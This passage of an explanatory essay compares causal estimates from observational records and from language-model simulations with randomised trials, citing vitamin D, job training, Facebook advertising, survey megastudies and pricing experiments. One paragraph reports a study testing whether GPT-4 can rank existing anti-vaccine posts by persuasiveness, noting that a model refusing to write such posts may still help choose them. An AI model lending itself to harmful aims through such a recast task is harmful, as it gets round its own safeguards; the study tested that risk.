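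Freeciv has an advantage here because its programmers wrote the rules to make a good game, not to test forecasters. But the rules are public, so a language model may have read that a Republic increases trade. It would then be recalling a documented effect, which is easier than working out what an untested course would do for a job-seeker. Lee and colleagues add that the other civilizations follow fixed rules, and that skill at predicting them may not carry over to human opponents who adapt.

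The problem is worst when the builder fits the simulator to the same records as the forecaster. Suppose the employment office builds a simulated town from its records, leaves out motivation, and assigns places on the course by a simulated lottery. The result is a gain of 26 points, as the model predicted, because the simulator treats the whole difference in the records as an effect of the course. This agreement doesn't confirm the prediction, because it adds no evidence beyond the records.

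## Predictive models of recorded data compared with randomised trials

The employment office could check its predicted gain of 26 points by holding a lottery for places on the course. Researchers have checked the effects of many other changes in this way, by comparing an estimate from ordinary records with the result of a new or existing randomised trial of the same change.

The comparison is fair only if both estimates concern the same change, the same sort of people and the same outcome. Trial estimates also have random error, so the two estimates would differ a little even without confounding.

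### Vitamin D

People with more vitamin D in their blood tend to live longer. *Serum 25(OH)D levels and mortality risk among middle-aged and elderly populations* describes a group of Americans, 2,345 of whom died during a median follow-up of about eight and a half years. *Vitamin D and mortality* pools eight European studies with 26,916 participants. Both adjust for other differences between people, which in the American study include age, income, smoking, weight and existing heart disease.

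On the trial side, *Vitamin D Supplementation and Its Impact on Mortality and Cardiovascular Outcomes* combines 80 trials with about 163,000 participants. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Vitamin D Supplementation and Mortality in Older Adults*, combined 51 trials. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about interventions for vitamin D supplementation?* gives a pooled result for 38 trials of vitamin D3, a common form of the supplement. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with more vitamin D:

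| Evidence | Comparison (blood levels in nmol/L) | Ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| American records | 75 or more against under 25 | 0.54 | 0.44–0.66 |
| European records | 75–100 against under 30 | 0.60 | 0.53–0.69 |
| 80 trials | Supplement against none | 0.95 | 0.91–0.99 |
| 51 trials, older adults | Supplement against none | 0.98 | 0.92–1.04 |
| 38 trials, vitamin D3 | Supplement against none | 0.94 | 0.91–0.98 |

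Suppose someone with a level under 25 has a 20% chance of dying in the next ten years. A model using the American ratio would predict an 11% chance at a level of 75 or more. That is 9 points lower, so an input search would strongly recommend raising the level. With the ratio from the 80 trials, the chance would fall by less than 1 point.

Health is a likely confounder. Skin makes vitamin D in sunlight, so people too ill to go out much will have less of it. *Vitamin D and subsequent all-age and premature mortality*, a review of non-randomised studies, reports a death rate 42% higher in people with low levels. The fullest adjustment for confounders reduces the difference to 19%. Better measurements of health might reduce it further.

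However, the trials didn't test quite the change that the model predicts would roughly halve the death rate. Many participants had enough vitamin D to begin with, and a supplement doesn't take everyone from below 25 to above 75. In the American records, people between 50 and 75 had a ratio of 0.59 compared with the lowest group. Moving one of them above 75 should multiply the death rate by 0.54/0.59, or about 0.92, which is not far from the trial results. For someone who starts between 25 and 50, the multiplier is 0.69. The trials rule out a benefit anywhere near the predicted halving for the average participant, but a severely deficient person might still benefit more than the average.

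### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde avoided this problem in 1986 by using the same treated people in both estimates and changing only the comparison group. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews his study and the long dispute that followed.

LaLonde used data from National Supported Work, an American programme of the 1970s for people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners, former drug addicts and women on welfare. It gave them up to a year of training and then helped them look for work. It assigned places at random, and the trial showed that the programme raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women.

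LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys. He tried seven regression models on six versions of this comparison group. Many of the estimates were large and negative, and they varied widely between models. Checking how well each model fitted the data gave little help in choosing the right one. More elaborate models, which also described who joined the programme, came somewhat closer to the trial's estimate but were still imprecise.

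The trainees were on average 25 years old and had earned about $3,000 in 1975. The men in one survey averaged 33 years old and had earned about $14,000 that year, and those in the other averaged 35 and had earned about $19,000. The men in the surveys would have earned more than the trainees whether or not the trainees had joined the programme.

National Supported Work took people with poor prospects, which made its training look harmful, whereas the employment office's course looks better than it is because motivated people choose it. An input search over LaLonde's data would often have selected no training, even though the training worked. We therefore can't correct for confounding by assuming that predicted gains are always too high.

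In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba challenged LaLonde's conclusion. They estimated each man's *propensity score*, the probability of being in the programme given his recorded characteristics, and compared trainees only with survey men who had similar scores. Their estimates came close to the trial's result, and they credited this to comparing only similar people.

To adjust for two years of earlier earnings, Dehejia and Wahba had to leave out men with no information for 1974, which removed 38% of the trainees. In this smaller sample, the trial's estimated effect is $1,794, more than twice the original figure. They therefore succeeded in recovering a different trial estimate from the one LaLonde's models had missed.

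Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data and found that several modern methods agree with each other once the comparison group contains only men similar to the trainees. But methods that use the same records can agree and still share the same confounding, so they also ran *placebo tests*, which estimate the effect of a treatment on something it can't have changed. The training couldn't have affected earnings in 1975, before it began, so the estimate for that year should be about zero. It generally wasn't, which suggests that trainees and survey men still differed in unrecorded ways, so some of the agreement with the trial may have been luck.

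The employment office could run the same test without a trial. If its model predicts higher earnings for people who took the course even in the year before they took it, the model is picking up a difference between those people and the others. An estimated difference of zero would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that the later comparison is free of confounding.

### Advertising on Facebook

LaLonde had a few hundred trainees and a short list of variables. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether much richer data would solve the problem, using 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. The median experiment had about 7.4 million users. Moakler works for Facebook's parent company, Meta, and the other two took part-time jobs there to get access to the data.

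In each experiment, Facebook randomly split an advertiser's audience into a test group, who could see the ad, and a control group, who couldn't. Typically, about 77% of the test group saw it. To imitate an ordinary campaign, the researchers ignored the control group and compared the people in the test group who saw the ad with those who didn't. They then checked the result against the trial's.

The models used over 5,000 features for each user, including age, interests, recent activity and earlier purchases from the advertiser. The features even included Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to do what the advertiser wanted after seeing the ad. One method, *matching*, compared users with similar propensity scores. The other, *double machine learning*, combined a model of who sees the ad with a model of who responds.

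The researchers measured effects as *lift*, the percentage by which the ad raised the rate of some action among the people who saw it. The medians were:

| Action | Trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In about four-fifths of cases, adjusting with double machine learning gave a better estimate than simply comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't. It removed at least half of the bias in more than half of cases. But its estimates for late steps still differed from the trial results by a median of 57 percentage points, when the typical lift was 5%.

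Gordon and colleagues think the main problem is the data, not the models. Facebook chooses which ad to show through an auction that depends partly on how likely it predicts the user is to respond. These predictions change during a campaign, and Facebook doesn't normally keep the details of each auction. The models therefore lacked much of the information that determined who saw the ad, even though they had thousands of facts about each user. Overlap was probably not the main difficulty, since similar users often differ by chance in whether they log in or scroll far enough to see an ad.

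### Where records came closer

The estimates had smaller errors when the ads were aimed at new customers than when they were aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Errors were also smaller when few people would have acted without the ad, which leaves less for selection to distort, and when a larger share of the test group hadn't seen the ad, which provides more people for comparison. Even in these cases, the average error was high.

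Data on the selection process can make a much bigger difference. Gordon and colleagues describe a study by Tunuguntla, who built his own system for bidding on advertising space and so had a record of every bid. His estimate of the ad's effect closely matched the result of a randomised trial. This is only one case, but it fits the theory, because the back-door condition requires the variables that link exposure to the outcome, however many others the data include.

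An accurate record of why each caseworker offered someone the course could help the employment office estimate the course's effect more than hundreds of other facts about that person would. The office would still need overlap, meaning that among people with similar records, some were offered the course and others were not.

### Whether the ranking survived

Biased estimates can still put options in the right order if their biases are similar. Gordon and colleagues sorted the Facebook results into tenths by the lift in the trial, and gave the median estimate for each tenth. Some of the tenths are shown here, from the weakest campaigns to the strongest:

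| Tenth | Early steps: trial | Matching | Double machine learning | Late steps: trial | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.5% | 32% | 23% | −1% | 33% | 12% |
| 3rd | 3% | 49% | 39% | 1% | 25% | 8% |
| 5th | 19% | 138% | 86% | 4% | 32% | −7% |
| 7th | 51% | 246% | 189% | 15% | 63% | 17% |
| 9th | 127% | 852% | 338% | 60% | 241% | 63% |
| 10th | 235% | 1,466% | 281% | 147% | 343% | 168% |

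For early steps, both methods rank the campaigns roughly correctly, even though matching has much larger errors. For late steps, the estimates separate out the strongest campaigns but hardly distinguish among the weaker half.

Medians also don't show how much individual campaigns vary. Among the strongest tenth of campaigns for early steps, a quarter of the double machine learning estimates were below −84% and a quarter were above 1,634%. An advertiser who used these estimates to choose between two campaigns could easily pick the worse one.

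A much simpler measure ranked ads by their effects more accurately. Advertisers often count *last-click conversions*, the purchases or other actions by people who had recently clicked the ad. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, compared this count with 2,226 trial results from Meta. Per dollar spent, the count overstated the true effect by a third on average, but its rank correlation with the true effects was 0.89, where 1 means identical order. The researchers warn that the count may work less well for search ads, because people searching for a product often already intend to buy it.

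The researchers also trained a model on the trials to predict the effect of campaigns that had no control group. Its predictions explained 88% of the variation in true effects, compared with 19% for the raw click count. If an advertiser continues only campaigns whose effect exceeds some threshold, decisions based on the raw count differ from those based on the trial in 12–20% of campaigns, and decisions based on the model differ in 8–12%. The model needs many trials to learn from, and with 50 it explained only 37% of the variation. It was also less accurate for advertisers it had no data on.

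Such a model would be less useful for an input search. Most of its accuracy comes from clicks and purchases, which are known only after the campaign ends. With only the settings that an advertiser chooses beforehand and similar background facts, it explained 35%. Searching over the settings would also reintroduce confounding, because the trials establish the effect of showing an ad, not of changing a setting. For example, if large advertisers choose a certain bidding strategy and also have better-known products, the model may predict a larger effect for that strategy even if it makes no difference.

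### Predicting who needs help and who responds

Two more studies compare predictions of an outcome with estimates of an effect. Like the Criteo advertising test, they concern whom to treat rather than which action to choose.

Companies often offer incentives to the customers most likely to leave. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) used field data, some of it from a wireless company, to compare this approach with targeting the customers the offer was most likely to influence. Targeting by risk of leaving did considerably worse. Two later field experiments, in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, also favoured ranking customers by the offer's effect, after allowing for its cost.

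*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied reminders to students in New York to renew their applications for financial aid. In a 2017 trial, about 25,000 students were randomly assigned either to get extra texts and emails or not. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then used the trial data to estimate what would have happened if the college had reminded only half the students.

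Reminding a random half of the students would have achieved half of the total benefit. Reminding the students least likely to apply would have achieved less than a third, although they might seem to need it most. Reminding those with the largest estimated effects would have achieved about 68%. A reminder was probably not enough for many of the students least likely to apply, while others needed only a small push.

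The best method combined prediction with a simple assumption about effects:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{apply})}{1 - P(\text{apply})} = \alpha(x) + \beta t.$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ depends on the student's chance of applying without a reminder, $t$ is 1 with a reminder and 0 without, and $\beta$ is the same for everyone. With $\beta = 0.3$, a reminder raises a 50% chance to about 57% but a 10% chance only to about 13%. Reminding the half of students with the largest predicted effects under this model would have achieved about 75% of the benefit.

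The main lesson for an input search is that an accurate forecast of an outcome can rank effects worse than chance would. Targeting the students *most* likely to apply would have worked well, but Athey and colleagues note that targeting the most likely or the least likely first had both seemed plausible, and only the experiment showed which was right. *Inferring Effect Ordering Without Causal Effect Estimation* (2022) examines when such predictive scores can be trusted to rank effects, for instance when one underlying trait drives both the score and the effect.

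An input search compares two predictions for the same person, so it wouldn't confuse a low chance of success with a large possible gain. But its predicted gains would be inexact even with random assignment. In the 2017 data, a difference of 10 points between two students' estimated effects corresponded on average to a real difference of only 6 to 8 points. The reminders were randomly assigned, so this exaggeration came from random error, and a search that picked the largest estimated effect would still need to shrink that estimate.

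## Language-model predictions compared with randomised experiments

A model fitted to the employment office's records learns only from those records. A language model also learns from text, including reports of randomised trials and explanations of how treatments work. If another town once filled a similar course by lottery and published the results, a language model may have learned that the course adds about 5 points, which the office's own records could never show, however many it had.

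The same text also contains many claims based on ordinary records. On vitamin D, for example, it will include both studies in which people with high levels lived much longer and trials in which supplements made little difference. A language model's prediction could reflect either kind of evidence, so researchers have compared such predictions with the known results of experiments.

### Simulating an experiment

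In most of these tests, the language model plays the participants:

1. The researchers write a profile of a person, with details such as age, education and political views.
2. They give the model this profile and whatever the participants in one condition saw, such as a message about vaccination.
3. They ask the model to answer the question that the real participants answered.
4. They do the same for the other condition, which may be a different message or no message.
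5. They average the answers in each condition and subtract one average from the other.

*Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the effect on one simulated person $i$ as

$$\tau_i = g(t = 1;\, x_i) - g(t = 0;\, x_i).$$

Here $g$ is the model's answer, $x_i$ is the profile, and $t$ is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it. This difference is a predicted gain. According to the paper, a major advantage is that researchers can observe the same simulated person in both conditions.

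However, only the profile is certain to stay the same when the treatment changes. The model has to infer everything the profile leaves out, and its inferences may change with the treatment. This is less of a problem for messages than for some other treatments.

### Seventy survey experiments

A study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, published in *Nature* in July 2026, used GPT-4 to simulate 70 US survey experiments. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance and used nationally representative samples, so the real results were unusually trustworthy.

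GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on an earlier version of the archive, gives a correlation of 0.85. The predictions therefore account for about 72% (0.85²) of the variation in the real effects.

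GPT-4 might have been repeating results it had seen in training, so the researchers separately analysed studies that had not been published or posted by the time its training data ended. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the working paper, so memory of the results can't explain the model's success. Some freely downloadable models also did well.

GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects much less accurately. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that its estimates were around twice as large as the real effects. People who forecast the same experiments also overestimated the effects, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an article on the study in the German newspaper taz.

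If the model always predicted twice the true effect, halving its predictions would correct them. A predicted gain of 8 points would become 4, and someone could compare that with the cost of the change. But halving every prediction leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help if the model ranks the options wrongly. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that people and the model make partly different mistakes.

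Survey experiments suit this method well. The participants read some text and answered questions about it, and GPT-4 received much the same text. It had little reason to infer anything about a participant from which message they had read. The outcomes were mostly answers to survey questions, whereas the employment office wants to know whether someone will have a job months later.

### Choosing among interventions

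A high correlation across 70 different experiments doesn't guarantee that the model can compare options that aim at the same outcome, which is what an input search requires. Suppose messages about an obscure regulation change opinions by about 10 points, and messages about abortion change them by about 1 point. A model that predicted 10 points for every regulation message and 1 point for every abortion message would achieve a high correlation over all the messages, but it would be no help in choosing the best message about abortion.

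*Megastudies* provide a better test because they try many interventions on the same outcome at once. Ashokkumar's team collected 15 of them, with 606 effects. The correlations were lower than for the survey experiments but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. The article in taz describes the predictions for these studies, which included field experiments, as much less accurate.

A simple calculation shows how much a lower correlation costs. Let $r$ be the correlation between predicted and true effects among the options, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true effects. If both are normally distributed, the option with the highest prediction out of $K$ will on average beat the mean option by

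$$r\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is again the average position of the highest of $K$ draws. Suppose there are ten messages and their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best message is then about 3.1 points better than the average one. Choosing by predictions would gain 2.6 points with a correlation of 0.85 and 1.2 points with a correlation of 0.4. Choosing at random would gain nothing, so even weak predictions are worth using when the options cost the same and someone has to pick one.

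The *Nature* study used its archives to examine several uses of the predictions, including pilot testing and selecting interventions. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could be used for harm, by identifying social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley explains, a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing collection. The procedure is the same as for choosing a helpful message, but with the opposite goal.

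Both uses start from a fixed set of messages that people had already written and tested. A longer search would have a language model write hundreds of new messages and keep the one with the highest predicted effect. The optimiser's curse would inflate that message's predicted effect, and the message might be unlike anything in the archives. If the same model wrote and scored the messages, the search might also favour phrases that the model wrongly rates as persuasive. A correlation measured on existing messages doesn't show how large these errors would be.

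The safest use of these predictions is therefore to decide what to test on people. Bickley suggests that they could supplement the small pilot studies that researchers run before expensive experiments. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* reaches a similar view. It says that simulated participants sometimes come close to real behaviour but are unreliable, and studies how to use predictions without substituting them for people's answers.

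### Field experiments and effects on particular people

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, which is usually what a decision-maker cares about. Chen, Hu and Lu built an automated system that uses language models to predict the results of such experiments, and tested it on 276 from the economics literature. Its accuracy was about 78%, according to the summary in *The AI interviewer*. They also looked for subjects on which the predictions tend to fail, such as complex social issues.

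The 78% accuracy rate is encouraging, but it is hard to translate into a predicted gain. Accuracy measures how often predictions were right, so a system could score well by getting the direction of each effect right, even if it got the size badly wrong. Well-known experiments are also likely to appear in a model's training text, so some of the 78% could come from recall, which wouldn't help with an intervention that nobody has tried.

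An office looking for the best change for one particular person also needs to predict correctly how effects differ between people. The course might help people who left school early and do nothing for graduates. Researchers call it an *interaction* when the effect of one thing depends on another, and a *main effect* is the average over everybody. *The AI interviewer* also describes a project by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants and reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

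Accuracy can also vary between groups. The *Nature* study found that GPT-4's predictions were broadly accurate across demographic groups, but Bickley reports some differences, with higher accuracy for white and Republican samples. Advice based on a search could therefore be somewhat worse for other people, even if the procedure is the same for everyone.

### Realistic answers and accurate effects

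Researchers can also fine-tune a language model, or train an existing model further for a particular task, on the answers of real participants. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They report that their best version, Socrates-Qwen-14B, improved the match with the distribution of people's answers by 36% on studies the model had never seen.

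A model that predicts people's answers more accurately may still estimate an effect less accurately. Suppose a message raises real people's support for a policy from 60 to 63 on a 100-point scale. One model predicts 61 without the message and 62 with it. Both predictions are within a point of the truth, but the predicted effect is only 1 point instead of 3. Another model predicts 50 and 53. Both predictions are 10 points too low, but the errors cancel, so the predicted effect is correct.

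Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how much this matters in practice. They used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, which compared 11 ways of influencing people's beliefs, policy support and actions on climate change. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each simulated the participants. Two simple regressions, trained on the participants' data, served as a comparison:

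| Average error, in points out of 100 | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| One person's answer | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Effect of an intervention | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The language models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting answers, but their errors for effects were about twice as large. The predicted effects weren't noticeably more accurate in countries where the simulated answers were more realistic, and the correlation between the two errors was only 0.10.

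Li and Ji then chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no intervention, as someone without an experiment would have to. This prompt, which included examples of answers from similar people, produced the most realistic answers in all three models, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error for effects on actions rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which instructed the model to reason from a theory of how values and beliefs lead to behaviour, made the estimates more accurate in eight of the nine combinations, but it was not consistently chosen by this method.

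Predictions of people's actions were less accurate than predictions of their beliefs. In the real data, the correlation between a person's climate beliefs and actions was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated data it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. The model seems to have estimated people's actions partly from their beliefs.

This could easily mislead a search for persuasive messages. Li and Ji edited three of the interventions to remove or reverse their persuasive content. Reversing it generally lowered GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on attitudes, as one would expect. But removing it from a message about scientific consensus raised the predicted effect on actions by about 3.5 points. A search for the message with the largest predicted effect on actions would have ranked the edited version above the original.

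These are small, older models, and newer ones might do better. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a test of two more recent models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, in which every member of a survey panel had a simulated double with the same characteristics. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) shows that the two models were often accurate on different questions. Pew titled its report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really*. The test compared levels of opinion, not the effects of an intervention, so it doesn't show how well these models would predict a gain.

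### A price that reveals other things

Some errors come from the question rather than from the model's knowledge of people. Gui and Toubia (2025) demonstrate this most clearly in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, where they asked how a product's price affects whether customers buy it.

Gui and Toubia chose 40 grocery and household products and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price. In a survey, about 1,000 people said whether they would buy each product at a price drawn at random. Gui and Toubia then asked GPT-4o-mini the same kind of question, having it answer as a customer in a grocery store. They collected 50 answers for each product at each price, for a total of 22,000 simulated decisions.

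The people bought less as the price rose, as an economist would expect. Purchases by GPT-4o-mini's simulated customers followed an inverted U, first rising with the price and then falling. The curve kept this shape when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which might have distorted the model's answers. A shop that raised a low price because the simulation predicted more sales would sell less.

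An earlier step of the study suggests why. Gui and Toubia had asked the model to fill in details that such a prompt leaves open. When they raised the current price, the model also gave higher figures for the price the customer had last paid, a competing product's price and the number of days before the product expired. In the human survey, the randomly assigned price couldn't change what anyone had paid in the past.

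These guesses make sense as predictions. An expensive carton of milk is more likely to be in an expensive shop, where the other brands cost more too, and a very cheap one may be about to expire. But they mean that the simulated customers differ in more than the price they face. Writing $u$ for the details that the prompt leaves out, the model's answer is roughly

$$\sum_u P(\text{buy} \mid \text{price}, u)\; P(u \mid \text{price}),$$

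while the experiment measures

$$\sum_u P(\text{buy} \mid \text{price}, u)\; P(u).$$

The same difference in weights separates a conditional from an interventional probability in the employment office's records. Here the confounding arises inside the simulation, even though the researcher chose every price herself. Choosing prices at random doesn't remove it if the model infers the other conditions from the price.

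### Adding details to the prompt

One remedy is to state the missing details so that the model doesn't have to guess them. Gui and Toubia first added demographic details such as age, income and household size. This improved the demand curve on average but didn't eliminate the problem, because knowing a customer's age is little help in predicting the price of the other brands.

The researchers then fixed the price of a competing product. For a pack of Coca-Cola that normally cost $8.26, they told the model that a similar product also cost $8.26. The simulated customers now bought the Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never when it cost more. Real customers are less consistent, because many don't check the other price or prefer one brand.

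The extra detail had changed how the simulated customers decided, because every fact added to a simulation becomes part of what the customer considers. Psychologists use the term *focalism* for giving too much weight to whatever a question mentions. An analyst who adjusts records for a competitor's price doesn't have this problem, because the customers in those records have already made their decisions.

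Gui and Toubia measured this trade-off with data from another group of people who had taken the same pricing survey. They added facts about each person in twelve stages and compared the simulated purchase probabilities with the real ones. With 14 demographic facts, the average error was 0.225, or 22.5 percentage points. It fell to 0.097 when they added a score for how easily the person spends money, then rose to about 0.2 as they added more facts, such as attitudes to risk and financial knowledge.

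One well-chosen fact helped a great deal, but adding a dozen more undid most of the benefit. Gui and Toubia could tell when it was best to stop adding facts only because they had the real answers, which someone using a simulation in place of an experiment wouldn't have.

### Telling the model how the price was set

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous prompt. "The product is priced at $5" can mean that the price happens to be $5 or that an experimenter has set it to $5. The two readings have different correct answers, $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y \mid do(X))$, so any model that gives a single answer, however advanced, must be wrong under at least one of them.

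The proof is correct, but it only rules out a model that is right under both meanings of a question, and a user normally has only one in mind. If most people who ask such questions want to know about interventions, a better model might learn to assume this. The user can avoid the risk of being misunderstood by stating which meaning she intends.

Extra detail can even make the experiment more ambiguous. Gui and Toubia give the example of a customer who has read an article about sugar and sees a sugary drink at a certain price. The experimenter might have chosen the price, the article or the prominence of the sugar content, and each would be a different experiment.

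Their solution, which they call *unblinding*, is to describe the experiment to the model. Researchers usually keep human participants *blind* by not telling them what the experiment varies, so that they behave naturally. In the new prompt, they told the model that the survey drew each price at random from a stated range, and that each customer saw only one price and didn't know about the random draw.

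The last detail matters because part of a price's true effect comes from what customers infer from it. They may take a high price as a sign of quality. The model's prediction should include such reactions, but it shouldn't treat the high price as evidence that the customer is in an expensive shop. The prediction can meet both requirements if the prompt specifies that the price was drawn at random and that the customer doesn't know this.

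Unblinding reduced the error in every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. Gui and Toubia also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their survey, always testing it on kinds of product that it hadn't seen in training. Some versions also learned from 10,000 records of online purchases at Amazon, which contained no cases of people deciding not to buy. The table gives the average error in the probability of a purchase:

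| Version of GPT-4o-mini | Blind prompt | Unblinded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blind training | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded training | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blind training | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded training | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Without fine-tuning, the blind prompt did worse than always answering 50%, which is never off by more than 0.5. Unblinding the prompt cut the error by a quarter, but the forecasts were still very poor. Fine-tuning on experimental data helped far more. The prompt's wording mattered again when the training data mixed experimental answers with ordinary purchase records. A model trained on this mixture with the blind prompt had an error of 0.233 when tested with the same prompt and 0.126 when tested with the unblinded one.

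The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning randomisation. The blind prompt told the model to be a customer, while the unblinded prompt told it to be an expert who predicts customers' behaviour. The unblinded prompt also gave the range of prices, whose midpoint was the regular price. Either change alone could have improved the predictions. A cleaner test would keep the role and price range the same in both prompts and change only the statement about how the price was chosen.

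### Wording a conditional forecast

The same ambiguity affects forecasting questions that begin with "if". Suppose the employment office asks a language model, "If this job-seeker takes the course, will she find work?" A good forecaster will consider what kind of person takes the course, and why. When the office asks instead, "If she wins a place in a lottery open to all job-seekers, will she find work?", the forecaster has no reason to do so, because winning is unrelated to motivation.

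For a forecaster that knew all the figures in the earlier example but nothing about this woman's motivation, the correct answers would be:

| Wording | With the course | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If she takes the course" or "doesn't take it" | 63% | 37% | 26 points |
| "If the lottery gives her a place" or "doesn't" | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5 points |

All four forecasts are accurate, but only the second row shows what the office would gain by enrolling her. The office has to change the wording of both questions, because comparing "the lottery gives her a place" with "she doesn't take the course" would give 52.5% − 37% = 15.5 points, most of which would still be due to motivation.

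The inference can also make a helpful action look harmful. Suppose someone asks whether unemployment will rise if the central bank cuts interest rates next month. Central banks often cut rates when they see signs of a weak economy, so a forecaster may give a higher probability of rising unemployment with a cut than without one. An input search would then select leaving rates unchanged, even if a cut would reduce unemployment.

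A lottery isn't always a believable condition. A central bank that announced it was setting interest rates by lot would alarm investors, and a forecaster might reasonably predict the effects of that alarm. A better condition describes a reason for the change that is unrelated to the outcome and has no important effects of its own. For the course, the office might offer a place to the next person on an alphabetical list after someone else moved away. A believable reason of this kind is much harder to find for interest rates.

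It is less clear how much such wording improves forecasts of real events. Gui and Toubia's test is closely related, but it concerns hypothetical purchases. The planned ForecastBench-Sim questions about civilizations that changed government on their own would allow a more direct comparison.

The office can check its wording with a placebo test, much like the first step of Gui and Toubia's study. The office asks the model how many job applications the woman sent last year, once given that she takes the course and once given that she doesn't. If the answers differ, the model is using the condition to infer what kind of person she is. The office can then try the lottery wording and see whether the difference disappears. Even if it does, the model may still be inferring something the office didn't ask about.

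## Experiments that carried out the input a search had picked

Checking how a forecaster reads a question can reveal some errors, but the most direct test is to use the winning input and see what happens. The test needs a control group, such as people who get the old version of a message during the same week. The difference between the two groups' results is the *realised gain*, which researchers can compare with the predicted gain.

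Many of these experiments use short texts, because a company can send different versions of an email at random to thousands of people and soon count the clicks. Companies call this kind of randomised trial an *A/B test*.

### Choosing between two subject lines

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, emails its users posts that might interest them. For years it used the first few words of the post as the subject line. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's attempt to write better subject lines with ChatGPT. For a post about a petition to allow backyard chickens, ChatGPT's subject line was more informative, but its click rate was only 56% of the rate for the post's opening words. Zeng and colleagues thought ChatGPT's line looked like marketing.

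Nextdoor then trained another language model as a forecaster. According to *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024), the training data came from A/B tests in which one group of users got ChatGPT's line for a post and another group got the post's opening words. The forecaster learned to predict which line would have the higher click rate. For each new post, Nextdoor sends the line that the forecaster predicts will have the higher rate.

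In a field test, using the forecaster to choose between ChatGPT's line and the post's opening words raised visits to Nextdoor by 1% and weekly users by 0.4%. Without the forecaster, ChatGPT's lines brought no more visits than the opening words did. Neither line was better for every post, so the gain seems to have come from choosing well between them.

This search had only two candidates, one of which was the line Nextdoor would have used anyway, so the optimiser's curse could have only a small effect. The forecaster also predicts only which line will win, not how many more clicks it will get, so there is no predicted gain to compare with the 1%.

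### Training the writer on past results

A company can also train the language model that writes its texts, instead of scoring finished ones. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) reports that Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra fine-tuned a model on A/B test results, and that its email subject lines got higher click rates than lines written by people. A model trained this way learns to write lines that resemble past winners. Most of the search happens during training, so the line it finally writes may have no predicted gain and no list of scored candidates behind it.

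Many companies have records of past emails but have never run A/B tests. These records can be confounded by time, because the season may affect both what a company writes and how people respond. If a shop writes about gifts every December, when people buy more anyway, a model trained on its emails may overestimate how much the word "gift" increases sales. Records of which articles readers chose to open have a similar problem, since people who open an article may already like its subject. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) covers training on texts and readers' responses to them.

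Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago tested a model trained on an online wine retailer's most successful emails from the past five years. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* reports that the model's emails performed about as well as those written by people and cost far less to produce. According to *LLMs and e-mail marketing*, a registered plan that appears to describe this experiment, 9,000 customers were randomly assigned to each kind of email for two weeks.

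The trial is good evidence that the retailer could save money on writing, but weaker evidence that imitating past successes makes emails more persuasive. Some of the past emails may have succeeded because they offered a popular wine or went out before a holiday, and copying their style doesn't give a new email these advantages.

### Replaying old headline tests

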